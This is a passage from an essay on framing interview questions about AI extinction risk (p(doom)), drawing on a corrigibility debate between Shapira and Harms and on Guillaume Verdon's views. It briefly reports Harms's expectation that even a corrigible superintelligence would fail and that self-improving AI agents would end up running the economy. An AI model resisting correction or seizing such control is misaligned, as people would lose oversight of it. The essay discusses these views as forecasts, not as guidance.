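Another LessWrong question, *People with p(doom) > 50%*, doesn't require waiting for a deadline. It asks whether any concrete result on current or near-future models would bring their estimate below 25 per cent. One of its examples is researchers completely reverse-engineering GPT-4 and building a system that works without deep learning. Going from 50 to 25 per cent takes evidence that is three times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't, and going from 90 to 25 takes evidence that is 27 times as likely. An interviewer could ask an accelerationist what result would raise their estimate above 10 per cent.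 Either answer would show which experiments matter to that person, though many people may not know until they see the result.

### The same opening with other questions

About twelve minutes into the corrigibility debate, Shapira asked Harms for his p(doom). Harms spent most of the next three minutes explaining why he disliked the question, then gave his range. His other remarks in the episode suggest how he might have answered the alternatives.

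| Opening question | Harms's answer, or the nearest thing he said | What listeners still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| What's your p(doom)? | 80 to 95 per cent, if the world carries on as it is | What he wants anyone to do |
| What is the least that would prevent extinction? | Companies should stop trying to build superintelligence | Who could make them stop, and at what cost |
| How likely is superintelligence, and how likely is doom if it comes? | He won't forecast a choice that people can still make, but thinks an attempt to build even a corrigible one would fail | Why he expects it to fail |
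| What should we see first if you are right? | An AI that is better than people at building new AI agents, which then build more | When it will happen |

An accelerationist guest would change the conversation more. When Guillaume Verdon was asked for his p(doom), he talked about path integrals and refused to give a number. If asked for the least policy that would prevent extinction, he would probably say that no regulation is best for now and warn about governments and companies centralising control of AI. He and Harms could then argue about whether a ban would make people safer. He would probably refuse to answer the split question too, since he thinks nobody can calculate such odds.

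The last question in the table would suit Verdon best. He expects no sudden take-off, whereas Harms expects AI agents to build better agents in a loop that leaves machines running the economy within months or years. An interviewer could ask both men how much of the work of designing a new model AI will do by the end of 2028, and how much faster each new generation will arrive. They could write down their answers and check in two years who was closer.
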